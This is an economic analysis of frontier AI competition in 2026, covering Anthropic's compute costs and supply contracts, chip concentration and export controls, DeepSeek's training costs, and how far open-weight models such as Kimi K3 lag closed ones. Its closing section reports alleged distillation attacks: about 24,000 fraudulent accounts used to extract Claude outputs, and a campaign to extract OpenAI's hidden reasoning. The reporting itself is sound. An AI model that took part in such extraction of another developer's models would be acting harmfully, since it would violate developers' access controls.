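A smaller company with the same research budget would lose heavily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If serving still took 15% of revenue, everything else cost about $12.4 billion. A competitor with half the sales and the same other costs would lose about $5 billion in the quarter. The true loss would be smaller, because some of those costs, such as sales staff, would shrink with the business. The calculation also assumes that a competitor must match the leader's spending to sell a comparable model,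 which followers dispute.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's spending keeps pace with its revenue, as Sutton's model implies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's computing bill at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion between the two quarters. Computing costs therefore fell from 70% of revenue to 48%.

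But new capacity takes time to build, and the contracts suggest that spending will soon catch up. Spread evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2029, the SpaceX deals alone would cost up to $33 billion a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's total computing bill at the second-quarter rate. Williams concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments. Two quarters are too short a period to settle the matter, and the share may have fallen only because sales grew faster than suppliers could deliver chips.

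### Serving costs

The argument for natural monopoly is strongest when serving another customer costs almost nothing, as with a film or a computer program. Serving another customer with a language model costs more, and Anthropic's serving costs rose by 135% in a year.

High serving costs make it easier for a small firm to survive, because they fall along with sales. With half its sales and the same research, Anthropic would have had a first-half computing bill of $7.7 billion ($6.5 billion for research and $1.2 billion for serving), which is 73% more per unit sold. If serving had cost as much as research, halving sales would have raised the computing cost per unit by 50%. Serving costs therefore weaken the economies of scale, but Anthropic still spends far more on research than on serving.

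Serving models also has some economies of scale. A server can process many requests together, and a company with customers in every time zone can keep its chips busy at night. But a developer that runs out of chips cannot take on its competitors' customers at any price until it gets more chips. Anthropic's capacity shortage in 2026 limited its growth and left more of the market to others.

The contracts also turn variable costs into fixed ones. A company that rents chips by the hour to serve customers can stop renting when they leave, but a company that has promised minimum payments for years ahead owes the money regardless. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, less than a fortieth of the $475 billion that Anthropic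 had promised its cloud suppliers.

If demand fell short, Anthropic and other developers with such contracts would have paid for capacity that they could use at almost no extra cost, so they would have a strong reason to cut prices. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that an established firm can deliberately buy capacity early so that a newcomer expects a price war. There is no sign that Anthropic had this aim, and the surge in demand is enough to explain its contracts, but the effect on a newcomer would be much the same.

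### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the computing infrastructure they use, so most of the buildings and machines appear in other companies' accounts. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started.

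Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had about 29% of the world's cloud business in late 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,410, the concentration index Akimitsu reports for cloud computing, which is below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The shares also cover ordinary cloud services such as storage, and are a poor guide to who owns the AI chips.

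New cloud companies can still enter the market. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year contract with a company called Volta. A month later Anthropic signed a six-year, $35 billion deal with Lambda, a start-up backed by the chip designer Nvidia (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). Since Volta won a $10 billion contract in its first week, owning data centres is not much of a barrier to entry in itself.

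Concentration is far higher among the companies that make the hardware. Nvidia sells most of the AI chips available on the open market, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also does close to 90% of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 8,100 for this step. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (index of 4,174), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits (10,000).

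These indices are far above those for AI models, but a monopoly over an input does not by itself favour one buyer over another. If TSMC made chips for every developer on the same terms, they would all pay too much, but none would gain an advantage over the others. TSMC's position explains who leads in AI only if some developers get chips and others do not.

### Access by law

American law has that effect on Chinese developers. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the government tightened the limits a year later to cover them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case but kept the newer Blackwell chips off limits. Dutch export rules have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, which makes it harder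 for Chinese manufacturers to produce equivalent chips.

Export controls on chips give American AI developers privileged access to an input in Hymer's sense, and are the clearest case of it in the AI industry. A Chinese developer cannot buy the best chips at the price an American developer pays, however much money it has. This advantage does not depend on any agreement between companies, but it lasts only as long as the policy. Chinese companies can also partly avoid the controls by renting computing power in other countries.

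Export controls cannot explain why Anthropic is ahead of xAI or Meta, since all three can buy the same chips. The controls also have not kept every Chinese developer away from the frontier, since Moonshot reached it with Kimi K3. They probably raise the cost of reaching the frontier in China and reduce how many customers a Chinese developer can serve once it gets there.

### Developers or suppliers

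If another company owns the scarce input, that company may take most of the profit. Nvidia's operating profit was about 60% of its sales in the year to January 2026, and TSMC's was about half in 2025. Anthropic's 11% is small by comparison. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive", so Peteraf's warning about bidding for a scarce input applies directly.

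Akimitsu argues that a price rise upstream hardly matters, because each input is a small part of the final product's cost, and that the real danger is losing supply altogether. That is plausible for gallium, a metal used in some chips, but it does not hold for computing power. At the second-quarter ratio of computing costs to revenue, a 10% rise in the price of computing would take nearly five cents of every dollar of Anthropic's revenue, almost half of its third-quarter margin.

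Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one chip supplier by spreading its work across several. It has built software that assigns tasks to chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which it says took years of investment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) describes the deal with AMD, one of the newer suppliers. A company that can move its work between four kinds of chip has a better bargaining position than one that can use only Nvidia's. Google and Amazon similarly benefit from designing their own chips, because they avoid paying Nvidia's margin on top of TSMC's.

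Three of the main suppliers, however, also compete with Anthropic and own shares in it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from its orders. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company has begun to lease chips in data centres that partners run for it, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years. The programme gives Anthropic more control, but Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of it. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, $10 billion would grow to about $15.4 billion in five years.

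The SpaceX contracts are the best evidence that the developers have an advantage of their own. SpaceX has its own competing Grok models, but it agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. If chips decided who leads, SpaceX should have kept them for Grok. It presumably expected to earn more by renting out the chips than by using them, because Anthropic's models bring in more money per chip. Parekh reports that SpaceX's AI business produced its first profit as a public company. However, SpaceX may have had chips to spare. Either side could also leave the first of these deals with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX had not given up the chips permanently.

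Computing power therefore seems to go to whoever can earn the most with it, and because it changes hands so easily, it is not exclusive to one leader. Most other developers lack the income and credit to buy it in such quantities. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's account, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cloud companies can borrow to build data centres because a tenant like Anthropic has promised to pay the rent. A new developer without customers cannot offer them that security, even if its methods are just as good.

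## DeepSeek's V3 and R1: how cheap it is to follow

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said it cost $5.576 million to train. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and eventually reported that the extra training cost $294,000. Following is much cheaper than leading, but both figures cover only the last step of the work, and a follower that wants to stay close to the leaders has to spend more every year. The low figures therefore do not by themselves show that contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars will fail to protect OpenAI and Anthropic for long.

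### What the figures cover

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
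| V3, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1, further training on top of V3 | about 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The total for V3 is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or eight weeks on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated that this excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. R1's $294,000 is even easier to misread, because a company without V3 would first have had to train a similar model. Together the two cost $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an earlier R1-series model, and the table in DeepSeek's report has no entry for training that model.

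The reported GPU-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to a model of V3's size and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported number. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower rental price per GPU-hour. A different rental price can therefore halve the headline cost without any change in the model.

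DeepSeek's total spending was certainly much higher. Renting 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million, more than six times the figure for V3. If the company bought them at, say, $30,000 each, it paid about $61 million, not counting buildings and network equipment. These are rough lower bounds if the company needed those chips all year, and they leave out staff and any other chips it owned.

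Lower salaries in China help keep DeepSeek's costs down. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so the model uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a small number that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the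 system lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrower range of values, DeepSeek scaled them in small blocks and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

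The slow connections between H800 chips were a problem for a model whose experts sit on different machines. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets them do both at once, and the router sends each token to at most four machines.

Another technique, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the model cheaper to serve. A model stores information about every earlier token while it writes an answer, and V3 compresses this information so that each conversation takes up less memory. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which lets it learn more from the same text.

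For R1, DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model generates several answers to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. This average replaces the second model that older methods train to estimate how good an answer should be.

To see roughly how much compute V3's engineering saved, we can compare it with Apertus-70B, a Swiss model trained on about as much text. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus, on newer H200 chips, or 2.2 times as many as for V3. Apertus uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, 1.9 times as many as V3, so V3's smaller number of active parameters explains most of the difference. OpenAI can use the same approach, and its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, fewer than V3.

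None of this gave DeepSeek an exclusive advantage in Hymer's sense, because it published the methods along with the model. Competitors could use the same methods to cut their own costs, and the leaders could apply them to far more chips.

### The fast-following argument

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use DeepSeek as their main example against the view that economies of scale will leave AI to one or a few firms. They accept that only a few companies can afford to build the best model. But they argue that others can offer something nearly as good about six months later for a fraction of the cost, so the leader has little time to charge monopoly prices.

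Part of their argument rests on the power law that relates compute to performance. In its simplest form, the prediction error is L = kC^(−α), where C is training compute and k and α are constants. With α = 0.05, about the value in the 2020 paper on scaling laws, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only 12% higher (10^0.05 = 1.12). Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. The leader therefore pays a great deal for a small improvement, and a follower can save most of that money by accepting a slightly higher error.

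The mathematics is right, but customers pay for finished tasks, not low prediction error. Suppose a programming task takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while a model at 98% finishes 13%. A small gap in accuracy per step can therefore produce a large gap in finished tasks, which may be one reason buyers paid six times as much for closed models in 2025.

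Goldstein and Salib cite the finding in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the cost of building nineteenth-century railways had fallen that fast, they argue, a competitor could have built the same line for very little a few years after the first company and undercut it.

### What a six-month wait saves

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a follower that waits t years needs r^(−t) of the original amount. Halving every eight months makes r about 2.8, or roughly 3. After six months, the follower still needs 3^(−0.5) = 58% of the leader's compute. It would have to wait 25 months for a tenfold saving.

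Goldstein and Salib get a more impressive result because they take the delay from one pair of models and the cost from another. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, which it matched, but OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost. For the cost they use GPT-4, which OpenAI trained for more than $100 million. V3 arrived 21 months after GPT-4 and cost about an eighteenth as much, though they describe it as arriving just a year later at a tenth of the cost. If the cost fell threefold each year, $100 million would become about $15 million after 21 months. The remaining difference must have another source, such as cheaper hardware, a more efficient company or a different way of counting costs.

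Newer estimates of r are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the most recent estimate based on the training compute of released models. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score and 57-fold a year in a weighted average. Two months later, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

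*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* arrives at only 1.6-fold, but it holds data and model size constant, so it leaves out improvements in data that a follower could also use.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Saving after six months | Wait for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 21% | 59 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | 42% | 25 months |
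| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 68% | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 75% | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57× | 87% | 7 months |

At MIRI's median rate, waiting six months saves three quarters of the compute, enough to make following attractive. By Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were only four months behind on average from January 2026. Waiting four months would save 60% of the compute at MIRI's rate, or 31% at the older threefold rate.

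The higher rates are unreliable. In MIRI's data, the compute needed to reach a given score falls between 2-fold and almost 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, and some of the trend lines are based on only two or three models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result came from two models known for using compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. Newer models may also do better on tests because their developers trained them for those tests. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold with a similar method, which it describes as quite unreliable.

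So tenfold a year seems a more reasonable assumption for followers than threefold, but mostly because the two rates measure different things. The threefold rate covers better pretraining methods up to 2023. MIRI's figures also include reinforcement learning and training on a stronger model's outputs, so they already contain some of the savings that the threefold rate doesn't explain.

Serving a model of a given capability has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied this through the prices of open-weight models, which competition between hosts should keep near cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year (90% range 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold), after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

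### Why following costs less than waiting would suggest

R1 came out four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train it and that OpenAI used perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, four months of progress would explain only about a twofold reduction. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the companies or from the advantage of going second.

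A company that follows a leader knows that the goal is reachable and can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. But in Epoch AI's data, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy a leader's product without much research of their own. A new training run also takes perhaps three months, during which the leader keeps improving its own models.

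Cheaper hardware contributes less. If the same money bought 40% more computing power each year, waiting six months would save about 15%. If the compute needed also fell threefold each year, the total saving over those six months would be about 51%.

Using the leader's outputs probably saves more. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's answers can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference by inventing, copying and distilling.

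Goldstein and Salib respond to the complaint about missing research costs by saying that OpenAI's published training costs also omit them, and that anyone can now reproduce V3 for about $5 million. That is fair for V3, since DeepSeek explained how it built the model, but nobody needs to reproduce a model that anyone can download. A company that wants to match the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic has to do the research itself, because no one has published it.

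### The moving frontier

The railway comparison is imperfect because AI users keep leaving models for better ones that cost several times as much to build. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, even as any given model becomes cheaper to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on its newest model and its spending grows fivefold a year. Six months ago it spent about $447 million. If better methods cut the cost of matching a given model threefold each year, a follower can match that six-month-old model now for $258 million, or 26% of the leader's current spending. A year later the leader spends $5 billion, and staying six months behind costs the follower $1.29 billion. At MIRI's median rate of cost decline, the follower pays only $112 million now,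 but its bill still rises fivefold in a year.

A follower that keeps its budget at $258 million gradually falls further behind. If it starts six months behind, it is 13 months behind after a year, or between ten and eleven months if costs fall 16-fold a year. It may still find plenty of customers, since many tasks do not need the best model.

Leaders' total spending on compute has grown almost as fast as the example assumes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so the cost of a single training run may have grown more slowly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, which gives followers more progress to match but does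 not show how fast the cost of a fixed capability is falling.

Goldstein and Salib underestimate the leaders' fixed costs for a similar reason. They compare perhaps $1 billion for training GPT-5 with about $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and more than $10 billion of revenue, and conclude that fixed costs don't keep competitors out. But a leader also has to pay for research on its next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing for research and training as on serving customers.

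### What followers spent later

Followers have published less about their costs since V3. In 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a cost of $530,000 for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 H800 chips. Like R1's figure, this covers only a late stage of training. MiniMax had already trained the underlying model on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips, tokens or GPU-hours it used for Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* assumes the company had a few thousand chips of the H100's generation, similar to DeepSeek, and reports that design changes made training nearly 2.5 times more efficient. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, 2.8 times as many as V3 uses. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as V3, with the same rent and efficiency per chip, pretraining cost about $15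 million, or about $30 million with twice as much text.

This is only a rough estimate for one stage of the work. Reinforcement learning has become much more important since V3, and Moonshot may have spent a lot on it. But even if the final training run cost several times the estimate, a company could reach the leading group in 2026 with a run that hundreds of companies could afford. It is harder to pay for the years of experiments beforehand and for enough chips to serve customers afterwards.

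### Does innovation need market power?

Goldstein and Salib add that some market power in AI may be desirable. If followers could copy every model immediately, nobody would pay to develop the next one. Patents address the same problem by giving inventors a temporary monopoly. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation is highest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be near this point, with about four firms at the frontier and followers that take away their profits within months. They therefore oppose regulating AI developers like utilities, because a regulator would have to choose among research projects and nobody can predict which will succeed.

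This is a good argument against freezing prices and products in a young industry, but a weaker defence of the present number of firms. In Aghion and Howitt's original 1992 model, more market power means more innovation. The intermediate optimum comes from a 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three others, which found it in data on British companies. Nobody has measured where AI developers are on that curve, so four firms could be too few or too many.

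Kenneth Arrow raised the classic objection to the idea that market power encourages innovation in 1962. If a company earns $10 billion a year from its current model and a better one would earn $14 billion, the company gains only $4 billion a year by replacing its own product, while a newcomer would gain the full $14 billion. A secure monopolist therefore has less reason to innovate. Fast followers weaken this objection, because a leader that expects to lose its $10 billion anyway has to keep improving. The defence of market power therefore depends on followers staying close to the leader, which becomes more expensive every year.

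Market power may also reward the wrong companies. Goldstein and Salib are answering Narechania and Sitaraman, who find concentration at several stages of the AI supply chain, including chips and cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave those stages aside. If chip suppliers take much of what customers pay for AI, high prices for models encourage AI research less than the patent comparison implies.

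Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible future in which the leading developers have enormous sales but profit margins of around 1%. Investors who expected such poor returns would be reluctant to fund the next model. So far, competition from followers has not reduced the leaders' profit margins that much. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after paying for the computing used to serve customers, about twice what it spent on computing for research and training. A lead of a few months was enough to fund a great deal of research, so there is little reason to think Anthropic would need more protection from competitors to keep innovating.

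## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: how far open-weight models are behind

A technical lead is worth only what the leader can earn before others catch up. In 2026, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, suggested that this period is very short. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on a broad index of tests, though the gap is probably larger on tests that developers cannot prepare for. American companies and officials say that Moonshot caught up partly by training on the answers of American models. Neither Moonshot nor any other developer is obliged to keep releasing models this good for others to download.

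### Two releases in four months

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so a company needs about twenty H100 chips just to hold the model in memory.

Moonshot admitted in its announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also placed it behind both, giving K3 57.1 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and Fable 5 59.9, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.1.

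Observers disagreed about how much ground Moonshot had gained. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Chinese models had supposedly been six to eight months behind and that the gap was now approaching "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers.

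K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training, followed on 23 October, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, as promised. The model improved much more at some kinds of work than at others. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks on a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. Its score rose from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test.

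In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at extended coding but scored 38 on scientific computing, where they scored 63 and 68. Enthusiasm on social media is weaker evidence than these scores, because the launch prompted allegations about paid influencers on X.

### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had at least the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is unsuitable because its tests change between versions. For example, K3 scored 57 on one version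 and 44 on a later one.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | First closed model to match it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

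Raschka names the closed models for K3.1 Pro and Ergo. The other three follow from the dates. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 exactly 95 days before K3's weights came out. That is nearly fourteen weeks, so "a matter of weeks" understated K3's lag.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is shortest at release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared and 93 days behind on 3 December. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, went from 175 to 177 days behind in its first two days. K3.1 Pro's lag is only 52 days if measured on the day customers could first use it through Moonshot's own service, twelve days before they could download it.

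Small differences in scores can also change a lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from January until June, when a new one scores 110. An open-weight model released in September is eight months behind if it scores 100, but only three months behind if it scores 101.

Such jumps may help explain why Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months for the first part of 2026, even though the gap on its capabilities index was 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

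### Why the estimates disagree

Other measurements give longer lags than the one Raschka gives for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Its estimate for general capability was three months in October 2025, and the average for early 2026 was four months.

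A comparison of open-weight and closed models on 17 tests, made before K3 came out, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. It measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart. For R1 and o1-preview, this method gives a lag of 4.3 months, the same as Raschka's 130 days. The choice of tests therefore seems to matter more than how the lag is measured.

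Developers of open-weight models may train for public tests more than others do, or take less care to remove test questions from their training data. Public tests would then make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The leading closed developers also have more business customers, whose feedback helps them improve their models at work that no test covers. The lag in everyday use could therefore be even longer than on private tests.

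Private tests, however, have two problems that would exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and faulty settings there can lower the scores. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which may have helped closed models reach some scores earlier.

The estimates also cover different dates and skills. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate a week before K3.1 Pro came out, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. On a similar index from Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 64% and K3 scored 41%, so the lag in cybersecurity may have shrunk since.

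All these figures exclude unreleased models, so they measure the lead in products rather than in research. Three months is a fair estimate of the gap on general tests soon after a strong open-weight release. For unfamiliar or specialised work, a gap of six months or more seems more likely, and a company deciding whether to replace a closed model should give that figure more weight.

### The same lag can hide a growing gap

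Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind closed models and still fall further behind in capability. If the best closed model gains 5 points a month, a model three months behind trails it by 15 points. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, the same three-month lag is a 30-point gap.

Raschka's scores suggest that something like this happened in 2026. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score of 323 by 9 June, Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's 337 by 1 September, and Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on 3 December. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored close to 323 and 337, the frontier rose by 5 points a month over the summer and 10 a month in the autumn. These rates are rough, because both models may have scored higher and a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

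A leader can probably charge more for a 30-point advantage than for a 15-point one, so the same three-month lead could become more valuable, but only with customers who need the extra capability.

### Training on a leader's answers

Xerox's customers could see its copies without learning how to build the machine, but a competitor can train its own model on a language model's answers, a process called distillation. A developer that sells access to its model therefore exposes part of its exclusive technology with every sale.

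Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distillation without permission, also called adversarial distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, mostly on programming, data analysis and the use of software tools, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

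In April the White House also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had secretly distilled American models, including Fable 5. The same week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports.

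On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

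Three weeks later, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, the intermediate steps that it hides from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for this.

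### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot denies that K3's performance comes from distillation. A representative attributed the improvement mainly to original changes in the model's architecture, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). One of them, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the computation needed for long inputs by keeping a running summary of fixed size, whereas an ordinary Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Another, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and Moonshot trained it with its own optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

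Others can confirm that these changes are real by examining the weights and the design. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes most of them as more efficient versions of known components, with Attention Residuals as the exception.

But the architecture cannot fully explain K3's rise to third place. Moonshot's technical report gives a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2, which came out a year earlier, and that figure includes better training methods and data. The gain is slightly below the older estimate of threefold a year. To reach third place, K3 therefore also needed a larger training run, better post-training or both, and another model's answers help most in post-training.

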